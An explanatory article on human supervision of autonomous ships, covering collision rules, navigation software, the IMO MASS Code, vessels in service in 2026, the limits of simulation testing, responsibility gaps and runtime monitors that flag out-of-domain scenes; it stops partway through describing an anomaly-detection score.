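# Human oversight of autonomous ships in rare and unfamiliar situations

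## Autonomous ships and the people who supervise them

An autonomous ship, officially called a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), can operate to a varying degree without human interaction. It relies on a navigation system, made up of software and sensors, that can navigate the ship without human intervention under specified conditions. Outside those conditions, someone has to notice that something is wrong and act. In nearly every current project, this is the supervisor, a person on the ship's bridge or in an office ashore who watches the navigation system and can step in.

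Interest in autonomous ships comes partly from a shortage of sailors. Nippon Foundation (2026), the Japanese charity that pays for the country's autonomous ship programme, points to an ageing workforce and shrinking crews on coastal routes. It also attributes about 80% of marine accidents to human error. That figure does not count the accidents that crews prevent, so it is not enough evidence that a ship with fewer people would be safer.

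### How a crew navigates a ship

The master (the captain) is responsible for the ship and approves a voyage plan before departure. The plan shows the route on the chart from berth to berth, with turning points, depths and waters to avoid. Officers take turns on the bridge, usually four hours at a time. The one on duty, called the officer of the watch, follows the plan, checks the ship's position, adjusts course and speed, and calls the master when in doubt. A lookout watches and listens. The officer may act as the only lookout by day, in clear weather and light traffic, but a second person normally joins after dark. Autopilots have held ships on a heading for about a century, so crews rarely steer by hand in open water, but an ordinary autopilot has no information about other ships.

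To avoid other ships, the officer relies on the 1972 international collision regulations, known as COLREGs. When two ships in sight of each other risk colliding, the rules usually make one the give-way ship and the other the stand-on ship. The give-way ship must keep clear by changing course or speed early, and by enough for the other ship to notice. The stand-on ship must hold its course and speed so that the give-way ship can predict where it will go. If two engine-driven ships are crossing, the one with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side gives way. An overtaking ship gives way to the ship it overtakes. Two ships meeting head-on both turn to starboard.

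The officer of a stand-on ship, which normally keeps its course and speed, may act once the other ship is plainly failing to give way, and must act once the other ship can no longer prevent the collision alone. In fog, when the ships cannot see each other, neither is stand-on. The rules also allow ships to depart from them to avoid immediate danger, and they put no numbers on words like "early". Officers rely on experience to decide what such words require, but programmers have to use some other method.

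### What the navigation system takes over

A navigation system does the work of the officer and lookout in steps, starting with sensing. Radar measures the distance and direction of objects in darkness and fog, but it can miss small wooden or plastic boats and gives little idea of what an object is. Many ships broadcast their identity, position and course by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS), which helps only with vessels that carry a working transmitter. Cameras with image-recognition software can tell a fishing boat from a buoy if it is visible. Satellite positioning gives the ship's own position, and an electronic chart gives the depth of water.

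Most navigation systems cannot yet evaluate sound signals or voice radio calls, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026). The collision regulations assume a lookout who can recognise sound signals, and ships also call each other by voice radio.

Tracking comes next. The software has to decide which radar echo, camera image and AIS message belong to the same vessel, follow that vessel over time and estimate its course and speed. From these it can calculate how close the two ships will come if neither changes anything. Let **r** be the other ship's position relative to one's own and **v** its velocity relative to one's own. The time to the closest approach is then

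t = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

and the distance between the ships at that moment is |**r** + **v**t|.

For example, a small container ship might be heading north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour) while another ship, four nautical miles to the north-east, heads west at the same speed. The distance between them shrinks at about 17 knots, and the calculated closest approach is zero, in about 14 minutes. An officer would reach the same conclusion without the formula, by noticing that the other ship stays in the same compass direction as it gets nearer.

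Collision avoidance turns this prediction into a manoeuvre. The container ship has the other vessel on its starboard side, so it gives way. The software tests possible changes of course and speed and rejects those that would break the rules, take the ship into shallow water or create a new conflict with a third ship. If the ship kept its speed and immediately turned 30 degrees to starboard, it would pass behind the other vessel, coming no closer than about one nautical mile. The last step is steering, in which the system turns the chosen manoeuvre into rudder and engine commands, checks that the ship responds, and then returns it to the planned route.

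The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, similarly divides navigation into voyage planning, situational awareness, collision and grounding avoidance, and route execution and monitoring. Sensing and tracking fall under situational awareness. Any of the four functions can be autonomous while people perform the rest, but the master must still approve the voyage plan. Because a ship can be autonomous in some functions but not in others, asking whether it "is autonomous" is often unhelpful.

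### Who watches, and from where

People's roles on such ships vary widely. In the least automated arrangement, software warns of a collision risk or suggests a course, and the officer decides and acts. The boundary between this arrangement and an ordinary ship is not entirely clear. IMO holds that more automation alone does not make a ship a MASS; autonomous or remotely operated technology must be "augmenting or replacing" functions that crew would otherwise perform. But "augmenting" could cover a lot of equipment already on ordinary bridges.

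When a crew supervises software, the system chooses and carries out each manoeuvre, while an officer watches and intervenes if necessary. People can also supervise the ship from a remote operations centre on shore, from which they can operate some or all of its functions. Somebody in the centre may also steer the ship directly, which is remote control rather than supervision. On a ship with no supervision, the software has to cope alone with whatever happens. The Code leaves little room for this because it requires a human master with the means to intervene in every mode of operation.

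An older IMO scheme, from a review of existing rules that its committees began in 2018, sorted ships into four degrees of autonomy. A degree one ship had automated processes and decision support, with seafarers on board ready to take control. Degree two was a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board, degree three was a remotely controlled ship without them, and degree four was a fully autonomous ship, whose operating system made the decisions itself. Many articles still use these degrees, but the scheme mixes up where the people are with who makes the decisions. If software navigates a ship while three sailors watch from the bridge, the ship could be degree one, because seafarers stand ready on board, or degree four, because the software chooses the manoeuvres.

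In rare and dangerous situations, the supervisor's task matters more than their location. Whether on the bridge or ashore, they have to watch a system that is nearly always right, notice when it is wrong, work out what is happening and act in time. An officer on the bridge can look out of the window and feel the ship move, while a supervisor ashore depends on sensors and a radio link. But an officer who has spent three uneventful hours watching software is in some ways more like a supervisor ashore doing the same than like an officer who has been navigating the whole time.

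The Code's description of a ship's modes of operation fits this view. For each mode, IMO asks which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, who or what performs them, who or what supervises them, and where these agents are. Under the Code's definition, an agent can be a human or software, so one program may supervise another, but the responsible master must be a person.

### Design domain, envelope and fallback

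The Code distinguishes the limits of each system on board from the limits of the whole ship. The operational design domain is the range of conditions in which one system or function can work as intended. It includes external conditions, such as wind, waves and geography, and internal ones, such as a failed component. The operational envelope describes the capabilities and limitations of the whole ship. IMO expects it to cover the area of operation, the weather, the traffic and the division of tasks between people and software. A traffic limit might be a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles.

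Suppose the container ship from the earlier example loses its forward camera on a clear afternoon in open water. The function that recognises small boats ahead can no longer work as intended, so it is outside its design domain. The ship can still be within its envelope, and the voyage can continue, if its designers foresaw the loss of one camera and showed that radar and the remaining cameras are enough in daylight with few vessels about. The Code calls this a degraded state, meaning that one function has left its domain but the ship as a whole can still operate within its envelope.

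Towards evening the same ship approaches a harbour full of fishing boats, where its envelope requires a working forward camera. It can no longer stay within the envelope, so it should enter a fallback state, which is defined in advance for this situation. For this ship, that could mean stopping and holding position outside the harbour. A ship may have several fallback states for different failures, and the Code also calls for contingency plans in case the ship leaves its envelope in a way that no fallback state covers. If the ship carried on into the harbour, it would be neither within its envelope nor in a fallback state, which the Code calls an unsafe state.

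The supervisor might override the navigation system at any point in this sequence, taking control of a function under autonomous or remote operation. If the ship's approved plan allows it, an officer on board could take over the lookout and collision avoidance while the camera is out and bring the ship in by eye.

A dead camera is a fairly easy case, since engineers can anticipate it and test for it years in advance. The envelope only has to cover degraded states that are "reasonably foreseeable". A tail-risk situation is a rare one with possibly severe consequences, of a kind that nobody designed or tested the navigation system for. The software may misinterpret the scene even when every sensor is working and the ship is within every limit in the envelope document.

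### The legal status of the MASS Code

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code as resolution MSC.595(111) at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. The Code is not mandatory. Its provisions are worded with "should", and governments choose whether to apply them. It covers cargo ships subject to SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety, together with their remote operations centres. It does not cover warships, high-speed cargo craft or passenger ships. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) gives the threshold as 500 gross tonnage (a measure of a ship's internal volume), and the resolution invites governments to apply the Code to smaller vessels as far as practicable.

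Press reports disagree about when it will become binding. The Maritime Executive wrote in May that this could happen "as early as 2028". IMO (2026) plans to develop the mandatory text in 2028 and expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032. Lloyd's Register, a classification society (a body that checks and certifies ships against technical rules), gives the same 2032 date, and the Coast Guard gives the same year. These dates are forecasts and could slip.

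Before then, IMO wants an experience-building phase in which governments and companies collect data from real projects and use it to amend the Code. As of early December 2026, the framework for that phase is not settled and is a matter for the committee's next session, which IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) schedules for 14 to 18 December. In *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, Kasimatis, of the classification society DNV, defends the voluntary start, arguing that the possible applications are too varied to fix rules without practical experience. The drawback is that national authorities still approve projects case by case and may ask for different evidence.

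### What is in service in late 2026

Japan has the largest group of autonomous ships in regular trade. Four ships in the foundation's programme have passed government inspection as autonomous vessels. The Genbu was purpose-built, while the other three are existing ships with the equipment added. Two support centres ashore can each assist several ships at once, and one of them is in a trailer that can be moved away from a disaster.

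| Ship | Type | Gross tonnage | Route | Autonomous service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia Dream Seto | Passenger and car ferry | 942 | Okayama to Shodoshima island | From December 2025 |
| Genbu | Container ship | 5,689 | Kobe to Tokyo, with calls between | From January 2026 |
| Hokuren Maru No. 2 | Cargo ship for wheeled vehicles | 11,413 | Kushiro to Hitachi | From March 2026 |
| Mikage | Container ship | 749 | Kobe to Nagoya | After inspection in March 2026 |

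Announcements about these ships describe their autonomy inconsistently. They often use the phrase "Level 4" for navigation without human intervention in a designated area under certain conditions. The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) explains that the label is borrowed from cars for convenience, because IMO was still discussing definitions for ships. The same release mentions reducing crews' workloads, but the foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026) describes the Hokuren Maru No. 2 as starting "fully crewless operations". The foundation has also stated its goal for 2040 in two very different ways, as half of domestic shipping using autonomous navigation and as half of the coastal fleet operating without crews. The Japanese ministry certified the navigation systems,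 and the evidence suggests that people are still on board. JST, a Japanese science agency, reported in December 2025 that the ferry's operator would make full use of the autonomous functions once its crew knew the system better.

The electric container ship Yara Birkeland has sailed under human supervision in Norway since 2022, carrying fertiliser between Porsgrunn and Brevik, a trip of about an hour. After about two years of service, the fertiliser company Yara reported that three crew members were still on board to supervise, and attributed this to regulatory issues. In February 2026, one technician in a shore centre began supervising the Yara Birkeland and two other vessels in a trial, according to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. All three vessels still had bridge crews.

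Vessels with nobody on board exist, but they are small and people operate them from shore. Reach Remote 1 is 24 metres long and surveys the seabed. Kongsberg Maritime, which supplied its design and technology, reports in *Remote control* that the vessel has worked commercially in the North Sea and that a second, Reach Remote 2, has arrived in Australian waters. The research institute SINTEF puts the reduction in crew at 75%, so a quarter of the people are still needed.

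Large cargo ships are further behind. The classification society ABS (2026) announced in June that it was working with a Korean shipbuilder, a shipping company and the navigation software firm Avikus on a ship with an unmanned bridge. The project is a concept study, with a technical publication as its planned result. In *MASS Momentum*, ABS vice president Michael Kei (2026) sees the industry as a whole moving from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards a range of supervised, autonomous and remotely supported operation that still relies on people, on board or ashore.

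## Why unfamiliar situations are the reason to keep a human

Nearly every autonomous ship still has a supervisor. Regulation is part of the explanation, but the usual safety argument would apply without any regulation. It is an argument from novelty, in four steps:

1. Testing covers only a small part of what can happen at sea.
2. Some hazards depend on what things mean, while navigation systems mostly calculate with positions and speeds.
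3. People can reason about cases they have never met.
4. A person should therefore decide where the system's competence ends, and take over beyond that point.

All four are plausible. Each also rests on assumptions that may hold for one ship and fail for another.

### How much testing can cover

Developers test collision avoidance mainly in simulation, because staging near-collisions with real ships is slow and dangerous. One widely used benchmark, the Imazu scenarios, is a set of 22 encounters between ships. *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* (2026) builds on an earlier method that uses these encounters and measures, among other things, how close the ships come to each other. The framework adds weather, which affects the sensors, and water depth, which limits where the ship can go. Ships commonly meet the dangers in these 22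 encounters during routine operation, so a system that passes them all has shown that it can handle familiar dangers.

In *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation*, Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test set of 4,049 critical traffic scenarios with simulated ships that react to one another. They note that the field has no standard for simulating interactive traffic. Their simulated ships also obey the collision regulations, which real ships sometimes break.

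Adding more scenarios does not solve the problem, because the number of possible encounters grows too fast. Suppose a tester describes another ship by its distance, bearing, course and speed, and tries ten values of each. One other ship gives 10,000 scenarios, two give 100 million, and three give a trillion. At one simulation per second, the two-ship cases would take about three years and the three-ship cases more than 30,000. Fog, a failed sensor or an officer who alters course halfway through would add still more scenarios.

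Testers therefore search for the bad cases instead of trying everything. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a case study with three vessels, one of which carries the collision avoidance software under test. The aim is to search automatically for combinations of ship movements that end in a collision. The software had a known weakness, which was that it could not take account of both other ships at once and dealt with them in order of priority. A search like this is a good way to expose such a flaw. But each scenario consists only of the paths of three ships, so the search cannot test how the software responds to something else, such as a swimmer.

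*From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios* (2026) treats coverage as the central difficulty and sorts existing approaches by whether their scenarios come from expert knowledge, statistics of recorded traffic, or generative methods. Generative methods can produce encounters that no ship has yet recorded, but these are still encounters between vessels, described by how the vessels move.

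Even a perfect test record would not show that a system is safe in unfamiliar situations. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*, which is about one in 1,350 for 4,049 tests. This bound applies only to the kinds of situations the tests sampled, which by definition do not include tail-risk situations.

This complicates approval. With ordinary ship equipment, an approval process can more or less guarantee behaviour. With machine learning, developers can measure performance within the range of the training data but know much less about what happens outside it, according to Murray, Rødseth and colleagues (2022), in *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships*. They also identify a problem that more data would not solve. The collision regulations generally deal with two ships at a time and rely on "good seamanship",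 so another ship's next move depends partly on the preferences of the people on its bridge. In their view, software is highly unlikely to cope with every encounter, especially one with more than two ships or with a ship that behaves erratically. A human officer cannot be certain what the other ship will do either, but can radio it and ask.

An autonomous ship may safely handle situations it was never tested on. For example, software that avoids every solid object will probably steer around a drifting tree trunk, even if no test set included one. Gaps in testing matter when the system's ordinary response to something unfamiliar is wrong.

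### Hazards that depend on meaning

An autonomous ship is most likely to respond wrongly when the danger is something other than the object its sensors detect. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a flag showing that divers are down, a line marking a forbidden area, and a vessel on fire.

A ship is due to pass a small anchored boat at 100 metres, a comfortable distance in a harbour. A common type of collision avoidance software scores each option for collision risk, breaches of the collision regulations and the effort of the manoeuvre, and the present course does well on all three. But the boat is flying a diving flag, and one of its divers surfaces 80 metres from it on the ship's side, 20 metres from the ship's path. The scores did not account for the diver because no sensor had detected them. An officer who recognised the flag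 would have slowed down or kept much further away.

A burning vessel is geometrically a stationary object like any other, and its position is known, but the size of the hazard is unknown. The vessel may explode or give off toxic smoke that drifts downwind, which calls for a wider berth. There may also be people in the water, in which case the ship has a duty to help and should perhaps go closer. With an improvised keep-out sign, painted on a board and tied to a barge, the danger is whatever led someone to put it there, and the sign itself may not be an obstacle.

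These examples do not all support the argument equally well. The collision regulations already prescribe a signal for small vessels with divers in the water, a rigid copy of a particular flag. A developer who thinks of it can collect pictures and train a detector, and the hazard is then no longer unfamiliar, though it still depends on what the flag means. The improvised sign is a better example because it has no standard form. The argument requires the list of such hazards to be endless, so that developers will always miss some. That seems likely for a busy harbour, but it is less obvious for a ferry crossing the same sheltered strait twenty times a day, where a few years of operation might reveal most of the hazards that occur.

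The supervisor must also be able to see what they are interpreting. A supervisor ashore sees the flag through the same camera that the software uses, so their knowledge of flags is no help if the picture is too coarse to show the flag.

### People and cases they have never met

Much everyday experience supports the claim that people can reason about new cases. An officer who has never seen a hand-painted sign at sea can still read one, and knows from life ashore why people put up such signs. Officers bring this general knowledge to the bridge without special training.

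Measurements of how well people judge unfamiliar situations are harder to find. Christensen and colleagues evaluated their software's manoeuvres partly by whether people accepted them, so the experiment could not show how good human judgement was. Judging still images of a harbour is also quite unlike supervising a ship several hours into a quiet watch.

A supervisor kept for unfamiliar situations also has a difficult job. If the ship does not recognise a hazard, it may not raise an alarm, and the supervisor then has to find the hazard by watching. Murray and colleagues think that nobody should rely on this, because they expect the automation to work well most of the time, and an operator will not stay alert enough to see quickly when to take over. They want the system to recognise that it is approaching its limits and call the operator in time. That would spare the supervisor the constant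 watching, but the human safeguard would then depend on the software detecting situations it cannot handle. It is reasonable to hope that it will do so when a sensor fails or a channel is crowded. The diving flag is harder, because software that has no concept of the flag may classify what it sees as a small boat with high confidence.

A related objection is that people do badly at things they never practise. A supervisor who watches software navigate develops much less feel for traffic than an officer who navigates every day. Yet perhaps once in several years, the supervisor has to take over in exactly the situation that the software could not handle. The MASS Code calls for training and emergency drills. But it also lets governments count remote operating experience as equivalent to sea service when a remote operator renews a certificate, so someone could keep a valid certificate for years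 without working on a ship.

Automation can also weaken the judgement of well-qualified people. *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain* (Albrecht, Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes automation bias, the tendency to give too much weight to a machine's output even against one's own better judgement. It also points out that skilled crew on board use signals that current sensors do not fully capture, such as an odd vibration or the way the ship responds to a wave. A supervisor ashore can intervene without these signals, but perhaps less safely.

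A human supervisor who handles rare events poorly can still be worth keeping if the software would handle them worse. In many unfamiliar situations a simple action is enough, such as slowing down, keeping further away or calling the master. Supervisors can practise these actions even though nobody can rehearse the particular surprise. But an unneeded intervention can itself cause an accident, for example if a stand-on ship, which is expected to keep its course and speed, slows down in front of another vessel. Whether the supervisor helps on balance therefore depends on how often interventions prevent accidents and how often they cause them, as well as on the supervisor's reasoning ability.

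### If the software learns to handle them

The argument for keeping a human to handle unfamiliar situations was based on the software of a particular period. Murray and colleagues wrote in 2022 about neural networks trained on fairly small collections of ship images. Christensen and colleagues work with vision-language models, which process both images and text and have learned from material across the internet. Such a model may never have steered a ship, but it has processed far more descriptions of fires, flags and warning signs than any officer has. In Christensen and colleagues' tests on harbour scenes, these models chose better cautious manoeuvres than rules based on geometry alone.

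This weakens the claim that only people can deal with meaning. Researchers can now test which hazards such models misread and whether people misread the same ones. Christensen and colleagues still keep the human in charge. Their software makes a short, cautious movement while the operator prepares to take control, and the operator can override it at any moment. They see the technology as a step from constant supervision towards one person supervising several vessels.

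Albrecht and colleagues think AI will probably outperform human operators at some point. They find it hard to say what further ethical barrier to removing the human supervisor would remain if developers can clearly demonstrate that a highly autonomous vessel is safe enough and its use raises no special ethical concern. They cite European Commission guidelines that call for more extensive testing and stricter governance when there is less human oversight.

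A better model can handle more situations, but somebody still has to find out which ones, and tests are least informative about the rarest. A situation that is too rare to test the software in is also too rare for experience to show that supervisors handle it well. Uncertainty about the software is a good reason for caution, but it is not in itself evidence that a human supervisor will succeed.

### An empty bridge in the open ocean

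One design leaves familiar conditions to the automation and everything else to people. Murray and colleagues recommend it partly because it makes approval easier. The authorities would need proof that the software is reliable within a restricted domain and hands over in time when it nears the limits of that domain, but not that it can handle every situation. People would handle situations such as encounters with other ships, heavy traffic, and scenes in which the model is very uncertain.

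In June, ABS (2026) announced a concept study that applies this division to a "conditional unmanned bridge" on a Polaris Shipping ore carrier with a capacity of about 325,000 tonnes. The other partners are Avikus and the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries. The crew would leave the bridge unattended only under defined low-risk conditions, such as an open-ocean passage. According to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*, the aim is to save labour hours as well as improve safety.

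Polaris's chief operating officer, DoHoon Kim, wants to use real operational data to set a numerical boundary between human and automated operation. In the study, Polaris will examine how its ore carriers sail and derive parameters from actual crew work, including response times. Avikus will define what the navigation system has to do, and the shipbuilder will work out changes to the ship's design. ABS will review the safety of the concept and look for conflicts with current rules. ABS's chief technology officer, Patrick Ryan, says the difficulty lies more in the interactions between navigation system, ship and conditions than in any single system.

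The open ocean is a sensible place to start using autonomous ships because there are few other vessels, plenty of deep water on all sides and usually a lot of time. However, a low-risk place can still produce unfamiliar situations. An unlit yacht with a broken mast, or a raft with survivors in it, is more unusual in mid-ocean than a ferry is in a harbour. Such surprises are less frequent in the open ocean and there is more room to deal with them, but the software is no better at interpreting them.

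The time a person has to respond depends on how far away the sensors detect an object. At 12 knots, a ship takes an hour to reach a stationary object detected 12 nautical miles ahead. If the object is a small wooden boat that radar detects at one mile, the ship reaches it in five minutes, and a crew member may need part of that time to get to the bridge. Human response times therefore belong in the definition of the boundary, as the partners intend. The definition must allow for a slow response on a bad night to an object that the sensors detected late, so average response times will not be enough.

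The boundary also moves the human decision earlier. On an ordinary watch, the officer judges from minute to minute whether something is odd. On the ore carrier, people would decide in advance which conditions allow an empty bridge, and equipment would then check whether those conditions still hold. This works well for conditions that the partners can write down, such as visibility, traffic density and distance from land. Leaving the bridge also requires that nothing strange is happening, which is much harder to specify.

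### What the MASS Code asks of people

One objective of the Code, set out in paragraph 1.3.5 of the adopted text, is to "require human oversight and control of MASS operations or functions", together with effective collaboration between people and autonomous systems. Under section 8.7, the crew and remote operators responsible for the ship should be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise it, verify its decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override it if required. This wording does not require a person to check every decision.

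Under paragraph 8.7.2, functions should be divided between people and software on the understanding that operating such a ship "without any human interaction has limitations", so the people responsible should "always be able and prepared to take over". This is close to the argument from novelty but broader, because IMO does not specify the limitations. They could include unfamiliar hazards, but also broken equipment or a fire in the cargo.

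The same paragraph calls for people to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task". No ship could meet this literally, because every change of control carries some risk. Paragraph 8.7.4 is more practical. It calls for people to have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before they assume responsibility, but does not specify how much time is ample. It is unclear whether an officer resting in a cabin on the ore carrier counts as "always able and prepared". The Code does not rule out this arrangement, since it allows the mode of operation to change between phases of a voyage if the ship's documents set out the criteria. It also places the master physically on board whenever there are people on the ship.

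Friedman (2026), a specialist in the law of the sea, argues in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that compulsory human oversight seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship as one whose systems work without human assistance or interaction. On this reading, the contradiction is acknowledged in 8.7.2 but not resolved, and it is doubtful whether a completely autonomous function can exist in practice.

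Friedman worked from a draft because the final text was not yet public. The adopted definitions leave less of a contradiction. They apply the word "autonomous" to processes or equipment, which must be designed and verified to determine control actions without human intervention "under specified conditions". A collision avoidance function can meet that definition while an officer watches it and is able to intervene, as long as it can choose a manoeuvre without the officer. The ship as a whole only has to be able to operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree", so it can still have a supervisor.

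Friedman also finds support for the objection in the draft's rules on minimum onboard crews. Under the adopted text, a ship's minimum staffing document specifies whether onboard crew or remote operators fill each position, so those rules do not by themselves require anyone to be on board. Friedman is also unsure whether remote operation could itself run without people. The adopted Code defines a remote operator as "a qualified person", although software may perform or supervise individual functions.

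A practical version of the objection remains. If somebody must always be ready to take over, the owner still has to pay, train and rest that person, which removes much of the economic case for autonomy. Companies then have a reason to give each supervisor several ships or other duties. Supervisors would then give each ship less attention, even though the Code's formal requirement would still apply.

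### Blame without control

Spreading a supervisor's attention thinly also raises a moral problem. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when an autonomous system causes harm and it seems right to blame someone, but nobody had enough control over the system to deserve the blame. Albrecht and colleagues mention the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian while driving autonomously, where neither the operator nor the designers seemed to have enough control.

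The usual remedy is "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. It requires a person to be substantially involved in the decisions and to have the expertise to assess them. Albrecht and colleagues call it the only answer to responsibility gaps developed so far, but warn that it easily becomes a formality. They imagine a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on. If the light stands for a serious decision by the software, the person has formally authorised the decision but added nothing to it, and is not meaningfully responsible for the result. Lack of expertise, time pressure or a poor radio link can reduce a supervisor to this role. A human veto over a highly autonomous system either slows the system down or, if the person hurries to keep up, becomes meaningless.

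After an accident, the supervisor may still be blamed for events they could not influence. Under the Code, the master is responsible for the safe operation of the ship at all times, whatever the mode of operation. Suppose the software misreads a scene and the first alarm sounds 20 seconds before a collision that only a turn two minutes earlier could have prevented. An investigator looking for human error could still blame the master, who was formally responsible and had a working override button. Having a supervisor would then close the responsibility gap only in the sense that there is someone to blame.

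The Code offers some protection against this. Companies that develop, deploy or operate the software should have mechanisms that ensure accountability for it. Ships should also log enough data to reconstruct what happened, including the automated decisions, and keep it for at least 30 days. These records could show what the supervisor was able to see and when. A supervisor who got 20 seconds could also argue that the ship did not meet the requirement of ample time. It is uncertain how much weight a court would give to a voluntary code.

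Removing the supervisor would leave the gap open and might also make the ship less safe. Where responsibility matters most, Albrecht and colleagues recommend that the person make the decisions from the start, while the software supports them or takes over the parts without ethical weight. Where a human veto remains, it would be fairer to hold supervisors responsible only for what they had the time and information to change, and to hold the designers and the shipping company responsible for how much time and information they provided.

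## How a ship detects that it is outside its limits

A supervisor who does other work between alerts depends on the ship to raise them. The navigation system therefore has to recognise when conditions are outside its operational design domain (ODD), the range in which it can work as intended. Under paragraph 8.3.2.2 of the IMO's MASS Code, an autonomous or remotely operated system should be able to "detect whether its current state of operation meets the ODD". Detecting that the wind has exceeded a limit is fairly easy, but detecting that the ship is in a situation nobody foresaw is still mostly a research problem.

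### Limits that a sensor can measure

Under the Code, a system's design documents should set out its limits, such as a maximum wind speed and wave height. Software on board can then compare measurements with these limits, though each kind of check has its own gaps.

| Condition | A way to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | Wind sensor, averaged over several minutes | A squall that has not yet arrived |
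| Wave height | The ship's own motion | Steeper waves in shallow water ahead |
| Visibility | Whether the cameras can see ships that radar detects | A fog bank where there are no ships |
| Position | Satellite position compared with radar distances to charted landmarks | A slow drift smaller than the alert limit |
| Sensor health | Regular signals from each sensor, and comparison between sensors | A dirty lens that hides only small objects |
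| Connection to shore | Delay, lost messages and spare capacity | Congestion that starts when the supervisor asks for more video |

An alert at the limit itself comes too late for the crew to change the plan. If the container ship from the earlier examples can handle wind of 15 metres per second, and the wind is rising by two metres per second every hour, an alert at 13 gives the crew an hour. Wind also comes in gusts, so a monitor that reacted to every reading might switch its alert on and off repeatedly. Averaging the readings over ten minutes prevents this but delays the alert a little.

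A crust of salt on a camera lens makes small boats harder to find in the picture, and this fault is harder to notice than a complete loss of picture. Murray and colleagues therefore call for continuous integrity checks. The system should estimate how accurately it has located and classified each object, and call the remote operations centre if the accuracy is too low. They also want such calls to be rare, so the sensors have to work well in all the conditions the ship is likely to meet.

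Both the ship and the centre need to check the connection, because the ship cannot report a failure over the link that has failed. If the ship sends a short signal every second, the centre can detect a failure when the signals stop, and the ship can enter a fallback state when the centre stops replying. The Code calls for monitoring the connection against stated requirements, and remote operators should know its status.

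Some limits combine several measurements. In *Staying on Spec*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) compared three monitors for detecting when a head-on or crossing encounter required evasive action. They tested the monitors with a one-metre model tugboat and a 2.6-metre model drillship in a laboratory pool. One monitor calculated the time to the closest approach from the ships' current movement, and another predicted a single path for the drillship. Their own monitor predicted a region that should contain the drillship for the next 2.5 seconds with a probability of at least 95%. It reacted as soon as any position in that region would make the encounter dangerous.

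In waves, their monitor recognised all eight head-on encounters, and the tugboat had no collisions. The single-path monitor recognised six of eight, with three collisions, and the closest-approach monitor recognised nine of ten, with one collision. All three monitors recognised every crossing encounter. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a monitor should allow for uncertainty about what the other ship will do.

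The predicted region is valid only if the waves resemble those in about 100 earlier runs, which the researchers used to measure how much the water disturbs the vessel. They later found that the disturbances in two of 60 runs in waves had gone outside the range they had assumed. A ship could make the same comparison under way and treat disturbances outside that range as exceeding a limit. But the monitor would still cover only positions, speeds and forces, which somebody has to choose in advance.

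### Why an unfamiliar scene is harder

None of the checks above raises an alert in the earlier example of the small anchored boat with a diving flag. The wind is light, the visibility is good and every sensor works, so no variable crosses a threshold.

One difficulty is that the operating limits people set for a ship may not match the limits of the data used to train its machine-learning software. A design document might allow "daylight, visibility above five nautical miles". That includes low winter sun over drifting ice, which may appear in none of the training images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft landing by camera, makes the same general point about system limits and data limits. It adds that engineers mostly use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the domain, which makes it awkward to ask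 them for a precise boundary afterwards.

Image-recognition software also typically works from a fixed list. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (2026) describes a benchmark in which software has to sort moving or floating obstacles into eight types: boat or ship, buoy, row boat, swimmer, animal, paddle board, float and "other". A ship can steer around an obstacle labelled "other", but the label doesn't indicate whether 50 metres is far enough away.

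A classifier of this sort can report high confidence in a wrong answer. A common design gives each type on the list a score and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100, even when the object belongs to none of the types. If the software labels a piece of wreckage "buoy, 97%", the 97% measures how much better "buoy" fits than the other seven types, not whether the right answer is on the list.

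Developers can try to measure the software's uncertainty separately. Murray and colleagues describe Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same image through a neural network several times and switches off a random part of the network each time. If the results vary widely, the network probably lacks relevant training data, and the ship should call a person. This could help detect the wreckage, but it is less likely to help with a diving flag on a buoy. Every run may correctly identify the buoy, so a monitor that looks only for recognition errors would not detect that the software has missed the divers.

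### Comparing the scene with past experience

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, proposed a monitor that needs no list of hazards. It measures how much the present scene differs from everything the robot met while it was operating normally. They tested it on drones and simulated cars, and Christensen and colleagues later adapted it to ships. In the ship version, it works like this:

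1. Before the voyage, developers collect camera images from normal operation. A vision-language model describes each image in one sentence, such as "two sailing boats near a ferry quay".
2. A second model turns each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The ship stores these vectors.
3. Under way, the software describes the current camera image and turns it into a vector in the same way.
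4. It finds the stored vector closest to the new one and calculates a score from the difference.
5. If the score is above a threshold, the ship raises an alert and calls a slower model to reason about the scene.

Let **e** be the vector for the current scene and **e**ᵢ the stored vectors. The score is

s = 1 − maxᵢ [ (**e** · **e**ᵢ) / (|**e**| |**e**ᵢ|) ]

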